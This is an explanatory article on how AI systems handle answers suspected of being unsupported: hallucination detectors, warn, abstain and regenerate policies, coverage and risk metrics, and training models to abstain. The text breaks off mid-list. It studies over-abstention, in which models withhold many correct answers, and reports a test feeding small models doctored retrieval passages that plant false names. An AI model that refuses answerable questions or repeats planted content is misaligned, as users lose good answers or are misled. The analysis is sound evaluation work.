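# Warn, abstain or regenerate: what AI systems do with answers they suspect are unsupported, and what it costs in questions answered

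## What is an unsupported answer, and what can a system do when it suspects one?

An answer is unsupported when at least one of its claims goes beyond the evidence it should rest on. This is usually called hallucination, though many writers also use that word for false statements. An operator can run a second program, called a detector, on each answer to estimate how likely it is to be unsupported. The operator can then have the system show suspect answers with a warning, withhold them, or rewrite them. With a warning, users still see the doubtful claim. Withholding deprives them of some answers that were fine, and rewriting takes time and may fail.

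### Where unsupported claims come from

A large language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the question and the text written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system appends one of the likelier tokens. The probabilities reflect patterns in the training text. This process does not look anything up, so it can produce a fluent sentence whether the date in it is correct or invented.

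In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, with an instruction to answer from them. The passages also give anyone checking the answer a source to compare it with. They influence the answer but don't determine it, so a model can produce unsupported content even when given the right document. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) cites figures from RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 model answers in which human annotators marked the unsupported words. GPT-4 put unsupported content into 9.3% of its responses, and weaker models did so in more than half of theirs. Those models date from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to current rates.

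### Unsupported, contradicted, false

Suppose a city archive runs an assistant on its website. The page that the search component retrieves holds two facts: the reading room opens Tuesday to Friday from 10:00 to 16:00, and readers must book a seat a day ahead. A visitor asks how to use the reading room and gets this:

> The reading room is open Tuesday to Friday, 10:00 to 16:00. You need to book a seat at least a day ahead. Entry is free.

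The last sentence has no support, but it may well be true. Many public archives charge nothing, which is probably why the model produced it. If the archive changed its hours last month and nobody updated the page, the first sentence is false even though the page fully supports it. A detector that compares the answer with the page will flag the harmless last sentence and pass the first, which could lead someone to visit when the archive is closed.

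Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the distinction formally. Write $R \models c$ when a reference text $R$ gives sufficient evidence for a claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ when $R$ contradicts it. An answer $a$ fails on faithfulness if

$$\exists\, c \in \text{claims}(a):\; R \not\models c$$

and fails on factual correctness if $R \models \neg c$ for at least one of its claims, or if any specific detail in it, such as a name, a date or a number, is untrue. The two tests agree about a bare correct answer, about a correct answer with a false detail added, and about an answer that contradicts the reference. They part over a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks, which fails on faithfulness and passes on correctness. "Entry is free" is that case, if entry is in fact free.

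The distinction between faithfulness and factual correctness matters in practice. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and compared the labels with those of automatic graders. Graders that applied something close to the faithfulness test erred mostly by marking correct answers as hallucinations. That is a defect for general-knowledge questions, but Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness is often what the operator of a RAG system wants. Human annotators of RAG answers also apply the test strictly. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) reproduces an annotator's note on an answer about making sesame milk by grinding the seeds and mixing them with water. The annotator wrote that the answer "might be correct" but counted it as a hallucination because the passages never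 gave the method.

An unsupported claim can also either contradict the source or add something to it. If the assistant had written "Monday to Friday", the archive's page would have contradicted it. "Entry is free" is an addition, because the page neither confirms nor contradicts it. Researchers commonly call a contradiction an intrinsic hallucination and an unsupported addition an extrinsic one, as in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026). Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, point out that a reader can check a contradiction against the retrieved text, whereas an addition is a sign that the retrieved text is insufficient. A system can correct "Monday to Friday" using the page it already has, but it can only delete the claim about entry or search again.

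These terms don't have fixed definitions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a newer scheme, from the benchmark HalluLens, in which "intrinsic" covers anything the text supplied with the question doesn't support, and "extrinsic" covers anything the model's training data doesn't support. Under that scheme, "Entry is free" would be intrinsic instead of extrinsic.

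### How a detector works

Detectors draw on quite different signals.

- **Agreement between samples.** The system puts the same question to the model several times and measures how far the answers agree, on the theory that a guessing model guesses differently each time.
- **Probes.** A small classifier reads a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, and estimates from them whether the answer is unsupported.
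- **Comparison with the source.** A classifier sets the answer beside the retrieved text and marks the words or sentences that the text does not back.
- **A second model as judge.** Another language model reads the source and the answer and returns a verdict.

Sampling needs no source document, but Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that it takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) also warns that agreement checks will not catch an error if the model is overconfident about the fact. For example, a model that has learned to associate archives with free entry will write "Entry is free" every time, but that agreement is not evidence that the archive's page contains the statement.

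Source comparison directly checks whether the source supports an answer, and it can run in tens of milliseconds. According to Rathmayr and colleagues, it is weak at catching fluent paraphrases of things the source never contained. It also can't be better than the retrieval that supplies the source.

Probes usually read the internals of the model that wrote the answer, so they can't be used on commercial models whose internals are closed. Rathmayr and colleagues avoided this problem by using a separate "observer" model, which reads the passages, question and finished answer in one pass without generating any text. A single probe on the observer worked for answers from six different models. However, *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes sometimes failed on subject areas unlike their training data.

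You can't tell much about a detector's quality from whether it is a probe, which reads a model's hidden states, or a judge, which is a model asked outright whether an answer is supported. Two teams compared the two kinds on RAGTruth and got different results, mostly because of training. Rathmayr and colleagues found that a probe separated supported from unsupported answers far better than asking the same model outright. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, a toolkit that runs several kinds of detector side by side, found that a small judge model beat every probe they tried. They had fine-tuned that judge on labelled examples, and without the fine-tuning the same model did worse than their best probe on all three of the benchmark's tasks.

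Detectors produce much the same kind of output whatever signal they use. In *SIRIN*, a detector returns a score between 0 and 1, a label, and optional evidence such as the suspect stretch of text. The label depends on a threshold, the score above which the system treats the text as suspect. Suppose the three sentences about the reading room score 0.04, 0.10 and 0.72. With the threshold at 0.5, the system correctly flags only the sentence about the entry fee. At 0.8 it doesn't flag that sentence, which is a miss, meaning an unsupported text that the detector fails to flag. At 0.05 it also flags the sentence about booking, which is a false alarm because the page supports that sentence. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a detector with better scores.

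Kamei and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a detector on 605 sentences, of which 501 were supported and 104 were not. It flagged all 104 unsupported sentences and wrongly flagged 19 of the supported ones. That is impressive, but the conditions were favourable because GPT-5 had also written the documents and the answers, and the researchers had inserted the errors on purpose. About one sentence in six was unsupported, so most flags were correct. If only 20 of 1,000 sentences were unsupported, the same detector, at the same rates, would flag those 20 and about 37 supported ones.

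### What the user sees

Here is the archive's answer again, with the third sentence under suspicion.

| Policy | What the visitor reads |
|---|---|
| Warn-only, general disclaimer | All three sentences, then: "AI answers can contain mistakes. Check important information." |
| Warn-only, highlight | All three sentences, with "Entry is free" in colour and a note: "No source found for this sentence." |
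| Abstain in part | The sentences on hours and booking, then: "We left out one sentence that we could not confirm." |
| Abstain in full | "I can't answer this from the archive's pages. Please contact the reading room." |
| Regenerate | "The reading room is open Tuesday to Friday, 10:00 to 16:00. Book a seat at least a day ahead. I found no information on entry fees." |

The general disclaimer needs no detector because it appears under every answer. Kamei and colleagues compared highlights in a single colour, highlights in separate colours for contradictions and additions, and highlights in separate colours with a short written reason for each flag. Under the regenerate policy, the system checks the new answer the same way it checked the old one and withholds it if it still fails.

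The harm from a false alarm differs greatly from row to row. If the detector wrongly flags the sentence about booking, a visitor who sees it highlighted spends a moment checking it, but a visitor who never sees it because the system removed it arrives at the archive without a seat. A miss has nearly the same effect in every row. The visitor reads "Entry is free" with no mark on it, though the site's general disclaimer, if it has one, still appears underneath.

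Real systems combine these policies and add others. Parchiev and colleagues built a system with three actions, called serve, retry and abstain. Before the model writes anything, the system checks whether the retrieved text can answer the question. A question only about the entry fee would fail this check, and the system would search more widely before giving up. A system can also pass the question on. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose, before answering, between attempting a problem and handing it to a stronger system. Without this training, models tend to overestimate what they can solve, and prompting alone did not reliably fix this.

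### Abstaining and refusing

The literature often uses the same word for withholding an answer that may be unsupported and for refusing a harmful request, such as how to make a weapon. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as any refusal to answer and groups the grounds for it into three: whether the question has an answer that the system could give, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the question and response fit human values. In the survey's scheme, each ground gets a value from 0 to 1, and the system abstains in full if any value is zero.

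The abstain policy in the table concerns only evidence and confidence. The archive example shows why it helps to treat refusals based on values separately. If a visitor asks for an archivist's home address and the retrieved pages include a staff list, the answer is fully supported, but the system should still refuse. Nobody would object to the system stating the entry fee, but it has no evidence for an answer. A better document would let it answer the question about the fee, but it should still not give out the address.

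Wen and colleagues also treat abstention as a matter of degree. They count a reply that declines to answer and then offers a guess as partial abstention, along with some cautious answers that include a disclaimer. They would therefore class some of what the table calls warnings as abstentions, so abstention rates from different papers may not be directly comparable.

### The reject option

The idea of a machine that declines to answer is much older than language models. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read characters printed on business documents such as bank checks. Worn print can produce a signal that falls between two characters, and Chow let the machine reject such cases. He assigned a penalty to each outcome, largest for a misreading, smaller for a rejection and smallest for a correct reading, and derived the rule with the lowest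 expected penalty. In a second paper, published in 1970, he worked out the relation between errors and rejections. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprinted both papers.

Chow's rule is short. Take the probability of the likeliest character, and reject if it falls below $1 - t$, where

$$t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}$$

and $W_e$, $W_r$ and $W_c$ are the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct reading. If a correct reading costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, then $t$ is 0.2 and the machine should reject whenever it is less than 80% sure. A guarantee comes with the rule. Every accepted character has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, so at most 20% of accepted characters will be wrong on average. Chow was candid about the price: rejection also throws out characters that the machine would have read correctly, and the exchange gets worse as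 the error rate falls, so that removing the last few errors generally takes a great many rejections.

Later researchers widened the grounds for rejecting. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer from the information it has (as with a smudged digit), from novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data (as with a letter from a new alphabet). The approach is now called selective prediction. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Chow's two papers and describes a form similar to Chow's, in which the system computes a confidence score, answers if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

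A check reader chooses among a short list of characters whose probabilities add up to one. Sarkar and colleagues, who work on image captioning systems, observe that no such list exists when the output can be any sentence, so a trustworthy probability is often unavailable and another score has to be used instead. Chow's guarantee does not carry over to that score. Rathmayr and colleagues report that their probe's scores were usable as probabilities on a test set where 34.9% of answers were unsupported, but became less accurate where the share was different. An operator who sets a detector's threshold at 0.2 therefore cannot assume that at most one in five of the answers shown will be unsupported, and someone has to label a sample of those answers to measure the share.

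## How are unsupported answers and coverage counted?

Labelling a sample of a system's responses gives three counts: questions that got a supported answer, questions that got an unsupported one, and questions that got no answer. Researchers calculate different ratios from these counts and often call any of them a "hallucination rate". Some of these rates fall when a system answers fewer questions, even if the answers it gives are no better supported.

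### Coverage and risk

Suppose $N$ questions arrive and the system answers a set $A$ of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, track two numbers:

$$c = \frac{|A|}{N}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} e_i$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of questions answered, and $e_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is bad and 0 if it is fine. The coverage $c$ is the share of questions that receive an answer, and the risk $r$ is the share of those answers that are bad.

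Zhang and colleagues count an answer as bad if it disagrees with a reference answer. Studies of abstention often count wrong answers this way, since short factual questions come with an answer key. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses the same two definitions for a system that judges scientific claims against retrieved evidence. The arithmetic is the same whichever kind of bad answer is counted, so if $e_i$ marks unsupported answers, $r$ is the unsupported rate.

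The share of sentences that are unsupported can't be used as the share of answers that are unsupported, because one unsupported sentence is enough to make a whole answer unsupported. Kamei and colleagues counted sentences when they tested GPT-5 as a detector. If, for example, 2% of sentences are unsupported and errors are independent, a ten-sentence answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure.

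### Three rates with one name

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The upper half of this table shows the published figures, and the lower half divides the wrong answers in three ways.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
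| Wrong, out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, out of answered questions | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

OpenAI calls the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly its hallucination rate. This rate is 26% for the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, and a reader could easily miss that more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Its error rate is lower than o4-mini's both as a share of all questions and as a share of answers given, although o4-mini gets slightly more questions right.

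The rates over all questions and over answered questions differ by a factor of the coverage. With $C$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones,

$$\frac{W}{N} = c \cdot \frac{W}{C+W}$$

so the rate over all questions falls whenever coverage falls, unless the answers get worse at the same time.

A narrower measure divides wrong answers by the questions not answered correctly. It shows how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), which tests the memory of healthcare assistants, defines its hallucination rate this way, as does *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions. The measure is reasonable, but its denominator includes every abstention, so a system can improve its rate by withholding correct answers.

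Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, 600 right and 400 wrong. If it instead tosses a coin before each answer and stays silent on tails, it will give about 300 right answers and 200 wrong ones. The share of wrong answers among all questions falls from 40% to 20%. Among questions not answered correctly, it falls from 100% to 29%, because the 200 wrong answers are now counted together with 500 unanswered questions. Only the share among answered questions stays at 40%, as it should, since a coin toss can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues also point out that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate without improving any decision.

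Real comparisons mix the two effects. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a knowledge graph, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the facts for 38.8% of questions. Llama's hallucination rate over all questions was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%, because Llama abstained more often. Recalculating from the same counts over answered questions only gives about 44% for Llama and 60% for Gemma, a much smaller lead for Llama.

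In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026), eleven models assessed, before answering, whether they had the information a question required. Coverage fell from 100% to 87.6%, and the mean rate of wrong answers over all questions fell from 13.1% to 8.9%. Withholding the same share of answers at random would have achieved more than a third of that reduction, lowering the rate to about 11.5%. Over answered questions only, the error rate fell from 13.1% to 10.3%.

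Any single score over all questions has to assign a value to abstentions. Zhang and colleagues point out that plain accuracy counts an abstention like a wrong answer, while a hallucination rate over all questions counts it like a right one. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy values an abstention halfway between the two. But on the AA-Omniscience index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a model that declined every question would still have ranked fourth of 36.

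### Comparing systems at matched coverage

The rate over answered questions can't be read alone either. Zhang and colleagues imagine two models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those answers right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% right. For 10,000 questions, the counts are:

- the cautious model gives 495 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and declines 9,500 questions;
- the bolder model gives 7,200 right answers and 800 wrong ones, and declines 2,000.

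The cautious model has a lower hallucination rate over all questions (0.05% against 8%) and lower risk (1% against 10%). The bolder model has higher accuracy over all questions (72% against 4.95%). None of these figures measures which model is better at choosing when to abstain. If the bolder model answered only the 500 questions on which it was most confident, it might also get 99% or more of them right.

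The way to find out is to make both models answer the same share of questions and then compare their risk. This is a comparison at matched coverage. If an external score decides what to withhold, the researcher moves the threshold until the coverage agrees with the other system's. (A model trained to abstain usually has only one coverage, so the threshold-based system has to do the moving.)

The same problem arises when comparing versions of a single product. Anthropic reported in a 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. These results alone don't show whether the newer model is better or worse at identifying which questions it can answer correctly, because the only change may be higher coverage.

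### The risk-coverage curve and the area under it

A detector with an adjustable threshold has many possible operating points, and the risk-coverage curve plots the risk at each one against coverage. To draw it, evaluators sort the answers from least to most suspect, then calculate the risk after accepting the first answer, the first two, and so on. With a useful detector, the curve starts low and rises to the system's overall error rate at 100% coverage, whereas random scores give a flat curve at that rate, apart from noise.

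Researchers often boil the curve down to the area under it, known as AURC. In the notation of *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), lightly adapted, $e_{(j)}$ marks whether the $j$-th least suspect answer is bad, and

$$R_{(i)} = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} e_{(j)}, \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}$$

which approximates $\int_0^1 r(c)\,dc$. Lower is better.

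Take five answers, two of them unsupported, which a detector sorts as supported, supported, unsupported, supported, unsupported. The risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average is 0.20. A perfect detector would put both unsupported answers last and score 0.13. Random order averages 0.40. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, uses the perfect and random values as the two ends of a scale:

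$$\text{relAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}$$

On this scale 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. The detector in the example scores about 0.25.

I think the area means little to an operator who has already chosen a threshold.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the area as an estimate of a system's risk when its coverage is picked uniformly at random, which is not how anyone runs a help desk. Two detectors can have the same area while one is clearly better at 85% coverage and the other at 20%, and only the result at 85% would matter to the archive. An operator with a fixed error limit would do better to look at the coverage at that limit, which *When should we trust the annotation?* also reports.

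Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, raise a different objection, that the area gives too much weight to errors near the top of the order. Suppose the unsupported answer in third place moves to first. The risks become 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the area rises from 0.20 to 0.50, which is worse than random order. Traub and colleagues propose dividing by all $N$ answers at every step instead of by the $i$ accepted ones. The two orders then score 0.16 and 0.24. Their measure substantially changed the ranking of scoring methods on five of six data sets.

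They also divide by all questions, which was misleading in the coin example. It isn't misleading here because they average over every level of coverage, so a system can't improve its score by choosing a low one.

### A thousand drafts

An operator has to pick one threshold. Suppose the archive's assistant writes 1,000 draft answers, of which 100 are unsupported. At the chosen threshold, the detector flags 80 of the unsupported drafts and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 supported ones.

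| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Supported | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Under a warn-only policy, visitors see all 1,000 answers, so coverage is 100% and the unsupported rate is 10%, the same as without a detector. Flags appear on 80 of the 100 unsupported answers but also on 90 supported ones, so only 47% of the flags are correct.

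Under an abstain policy, visitors see only the 830 unflagged answers. Coverage is 83%, and 20 of the 830 answers are unsupported, a rate of 2.4%. The policy also withholds 90 good answers, some of which a regenerate policy would try to recover. Withholding 170 drafts at random would have removed only about 17 unsupported answers and left the rate at 10%.

A formula connects the two policies. It is a special case of one that Zhang and colleagues derive, for systems that withhold drafts without changing them. If $r_0$ is the unsupported rate before anything is withheld and $p$ is the share of withheld drafts that really are unsupported, then

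$$r(c) = \frac{r_0 - (1-c)\,p}{c}$$

With $r_0 = 0.10$, $c = 0.83$ and $p = 0.47$, this gives 2.4% again. At a fixed coverage, a better detector can change only $p$ on the right-hand side, so the share of correct flags under a warning also determines the unsupported rate under abstention.

The 90 lost answers are easy to count here because the drafts exist and someone can label them. A model that declines before writing anything leaves no draft, so *Do I Really Know?* (2026) instead counts the questions that the original model answered correctly and the modified model refuses. The loss can be large; in Şenol's experiment, 69% of the abstentions under the main method withheld a good answer.

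### When unsupported answers are rare

Now suppose the archive switches to a better model, and only 20 of 1,000 drafts are unsupported. The same detector still catches 80% of the unsupported drafts and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

| | 100 unsupported drafts | 20 unsupported drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts flagged | 170 | 114 |
| Flags that are right | 80 (47%) | 16 (14%) |
| Coverage if the system abstains | 83% | 88.6% |
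| Unsupported rate if it abstains | 2.4% | 0.45% |
| Good answers lost if it abstains | 90 | 98 |
| Good answers lost per unsupported answer withheld | 1.1 | 6.1 |

The assistant has improved and its warnings have become much less believable. Six flags in seven are now false alarms. This follows from Bayes' rule. If $\pi$ is the share of drafts that are unsupported, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the share of supported drafts that it wrongly flags, the odds that a flag is right are

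$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{d}{f}$$

The detector affects the share of flags that are correct only through the ratio $d/f$, which is 8 in both columns. For half the flags to be correct when 2% of drafts are unsupported, the ratio would have to be 49. A detector that caught 80% of unsupported drafts could then wrongly flag at most about 1.6% of supported ones.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports this problem in programs that check whether the references in scientific papers are genuine. In its main test set, 54% of the references were faulty. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 15% of the valid ones, so about 87% of its flags were right. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of faulty references in conference submissions. At that share, with the same two rates, only about 11% of its flags would be right.

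At that share, no independent checker that Kim and colleagues tested would be right in more than about 16% of its flags. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached that figure but caught fewer than half of the faulty references. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91%, but it also flagged 70% of the valid references, so fewer than one in 35 of its flags would be right. Since a person has to review every flag before accusing an author, Kim and colleagues conclude that the false-alarm rate largely decides whether a checker is usable. These programs check bibliographic details, not whether a source backs a claim, but the same arithmetic applies to both tasks.

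An operator who has measured $d$ and $f$ on a test set with many errors can put the expected $\pi$ into the formula before launch. This assumes that $d$ and $f$ stay the same on real questions, but they may not, because the mix of questions also changes. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set thresholds meant to keep the error rate among answered questions under a chosen limit. When the mix of question groups shifted, the error rate under a single overall threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

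### Counting what users accept

The counts used so far don't measure whether a warning helps, because they cover only what the system displays, and a warning can only work through what the reader does next. Under these counts, warning leaves coverage at 100% and the unsupported rate at 10%, even with a perfect detector.

In the earlier example, all 1,000 drafts are shown, including the 100 unsupported ones. If visitors accept every unflagged answer, the outcome depends on how they treat the 170 flagged ones.

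| What visitors do with flagged answers | Unsupported answers accepted | Supported answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flag | 100 | 0 |
| Discard the answer | 20 | 90 |
| Check every one, correctly | 20 | 0 |
| Check 30% correctly, accept the rest | 76 | 0 |

The system's output is identical in all four rows. Visitors who discard every flagged answer end up with the same answers as if the system had abstained on those questions. Visitors who check everything do better because they keep the 90 good answers, but they have to make 170 checks.

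*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behavior, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. Asking users whether they trust flagged answers less would therefore not show how many they accept.

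In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their minds. The study counted only cases where the first decision differed from the recommendation. Over-reliance was the share of wrong recommendations in those cases that people switched to, and under-reliance was the share of right ones they did not switch to. Leaving out cases of initial agreement makes sense, because someone who already held the same wrong view didn't get it from the AI. But most visitors to the archive's website have no first answer of their own, so a study of the site's warnings would have to record directly which answers they acted on and which they checked.

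These definitions also concern incorrect advice, but an unsupported answer may be correct. A visitor who believes the unsupported answer "Entry is free" and pays nothing at the door has not over-relied in this sense. To judge a warning against the archive's own standard, someone has to check whether the archive's pages support each answer, then count how many unsupported answers visitors accepted.

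## What does abstaining gain, and how many good answers does it cost?

An operator can prompt a model to decline when unsure, train it to decline, or let it answer and withhold any answer that a detector flags as suspect. All three methods can lower the rate of unsupported answers, but they also lose good ones. In the experiments below, the loss ranges from about one good item for every five bad ones withheld to six good items for every bad one. It depends mainly on how well the system tells good answers from bad ones and how low an error rate the operator demands. Many of these experiments count wrong answers rather than unsupported ones.

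### Asking the model to abstain

The simplest method is a line in the prompt telling the model to decline if the retrieved passages don't contain enough information. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small open models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) with 1,000 questions from two public collections. Each question came with five passages, in several versions. In one version the passages contained the answer, and in another they were on topic but lacked it. For a misleading version, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one, so that a passage about the singer Tami Lynn named Anne Archer instead. About half of the questions allowed a clean swap.

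With the instruction, the models answered at most 1% of the questions whose passages lacked the answer. But when a passage had been doctored, they answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Asking the models to reason first about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the 41.6% only to 37.8%.

"Anne Archer" is false but supported, like the outdated opening hours on the archive's page, so comparing it with the source would not catch the error either. The instruction makes the model check whether the passages contain an answer, and the doctored passages do. The version without an answer in its passages is the one that tests for unsupported answers, and the instruction worked almost perfectly there.

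Even when the passages contained the answer, the instruction cut the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers that became abstentions, about 205 had been wrong and 173 right.

Setiawan also tried two checks against doctored passages. In both, the model answers the question again from memory, without any passages. One check abstains if the wording of the two answers differs. The other uses a small classifier to look for a passage that contradicts the answer from memory, and abstains if it finds one. Both checks keep the original decision if the model isn't confident in its answer from memory.

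| Method | Answered, doctored passage | Answered, good passages | Right answers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction | 41.6% | 79.3% | (baseline) |
| Instruction and reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Instruction and wording check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Instruction and contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column gives the share of questions that each other method declined, out of those the model answered correctly from good passages under the plain instruction. The two checks look equally safe on doctored passages, but the wording check rejects half of the right answers and the contradiction check rejects less than a third. One likely reason is that two correct answers can differ in wording, especially when the question takes several steps.

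Setiawan acknowledges that neither check is ready for use. Both rely on the model's memory, so they do little for questions that the model can't answer without passages. One model declined 95% of one collection's questions when it had no passages, and on that collection both checks lowered the share of doctored questions it answered only slightly, from 13.6% to 13.0%. Setiawan also didn't test larger models, which may behave differently.

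### Training the model to abstain

Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *KGHaluBench* asks for short descriptions of people or things without inviting the model to decline. Llama-3.1-8B declined 31% of the questions and Gemma-2-9B only 2.5%, which accounts for the twofold gap between their hallucination rates over all questions. GPT-5 declined 10% and GPT-5-mini 50%, yet each hallucinated about 8% of the descriptions it gave.

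Frequent abstention doesn't guarantee good answers. GPT-oss-20b declined 56% of the questions, and half of its remaining descriptions still failed the check.

Developers can train models directly to abstain. One method, R-Tuning, finds training questions that the model gets wrong and teaches it to express uncertainty on them. A newer method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, which is more than abstaining earns when $p$ is above one half.

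Changing the reward for abstaining should change how cautious the model becomes. If an abstention earns $a$, the break-even probability is $(1+a)/2$, which is 75% for $a = 0.5$ and 25% for $a = -0.5$. Zhang and colleagues trained models with three values of $a$, and coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth, the model answered more questions when abstaining earned a reward (45.5%) than when it carried a penalty (38.2%), the opposite of the expected effect. So even retraining with a different reward may not give an operator the coverage they want.

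### Better answers or better abstention?

Training to abstain changes the answers as well as the decision to give them. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues extend the formula that links coverage to the error rate:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

As before, $r_0$ is the error rate before any abstention. $G_{\text{dis}}$ replaces the earlier $p$ and is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of corrections (wrong answers that training corrected minus right answers that it made wrong) divided by the number of questions answered.

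Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After training, it declines 300 of them, including 240 it previously got wrong, and answers the other 700. If its answers to those 700 stayed the same, 160 would be wrong, or 22.9%. If training also corrected 50 of those wrong answers and spoiled 15 right ones, 125 would be wrong, or 17.9%. The further drop of 5 percentage points comes from the changed answers rather than from abstaining.

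Zhang and colleagues found almost exactly this when they compared TruthRL with withholding the original model's least certain answers at the same coverage. They tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, and measured certainty by semantic entropy, which is based on how far sampled answers agree in meaning. The original model was wrong on 84.6% of the questions withheld this way, and on 84.3% of those TruthRL declined to answer. TruthRL still had a lower error rate, at 26.9% against 31.3%. Its better answers reduced the rate by about 5 points on average, which accounts for the whole difference.

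The choice of score matters a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues used the average probability of the answer's tokens instead of semantic entropy, the model had gotten only 59.5% of the withheld questions wrong, and TruthRL looked much better at abstaining.

If TruthRL's advantage comes from its answers, ordinary training for accuracy should provide it too. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained each model only to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining, and then used an external score to decide which answers to withhold. With a probe as the score, this method, called TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"), had an error rate at matched coverage that was on average 1.5 points below TruthRL's, 8.1 below R-Tuning's and 9.4 below that of UCPO, another reinforcement-learning method.

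TAPS's lead over TruthRL is not very reliable. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons, but its advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B, and its error rate was slightly higher than TruthRL's on the other two. The stronger argument for TAPS is that it does about as well as TruthRL and lets the operator choose the coverage. It requires refitting the probe after training, because accuracy training often weakened the models' original confidence signals.

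Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, reached a similar view with a different model, Qwen3-14B. Their reinforcement learning produced no consistent gains. They did better by leaving the answering model alone and training a separate selector on 8,000 of its answers, each labelled right or wrong. The baseline was to ask the original model whether its own answer was true. For every 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the results were:

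- with the baseline, 202 answers shown, about 156 right and 46 wrong;
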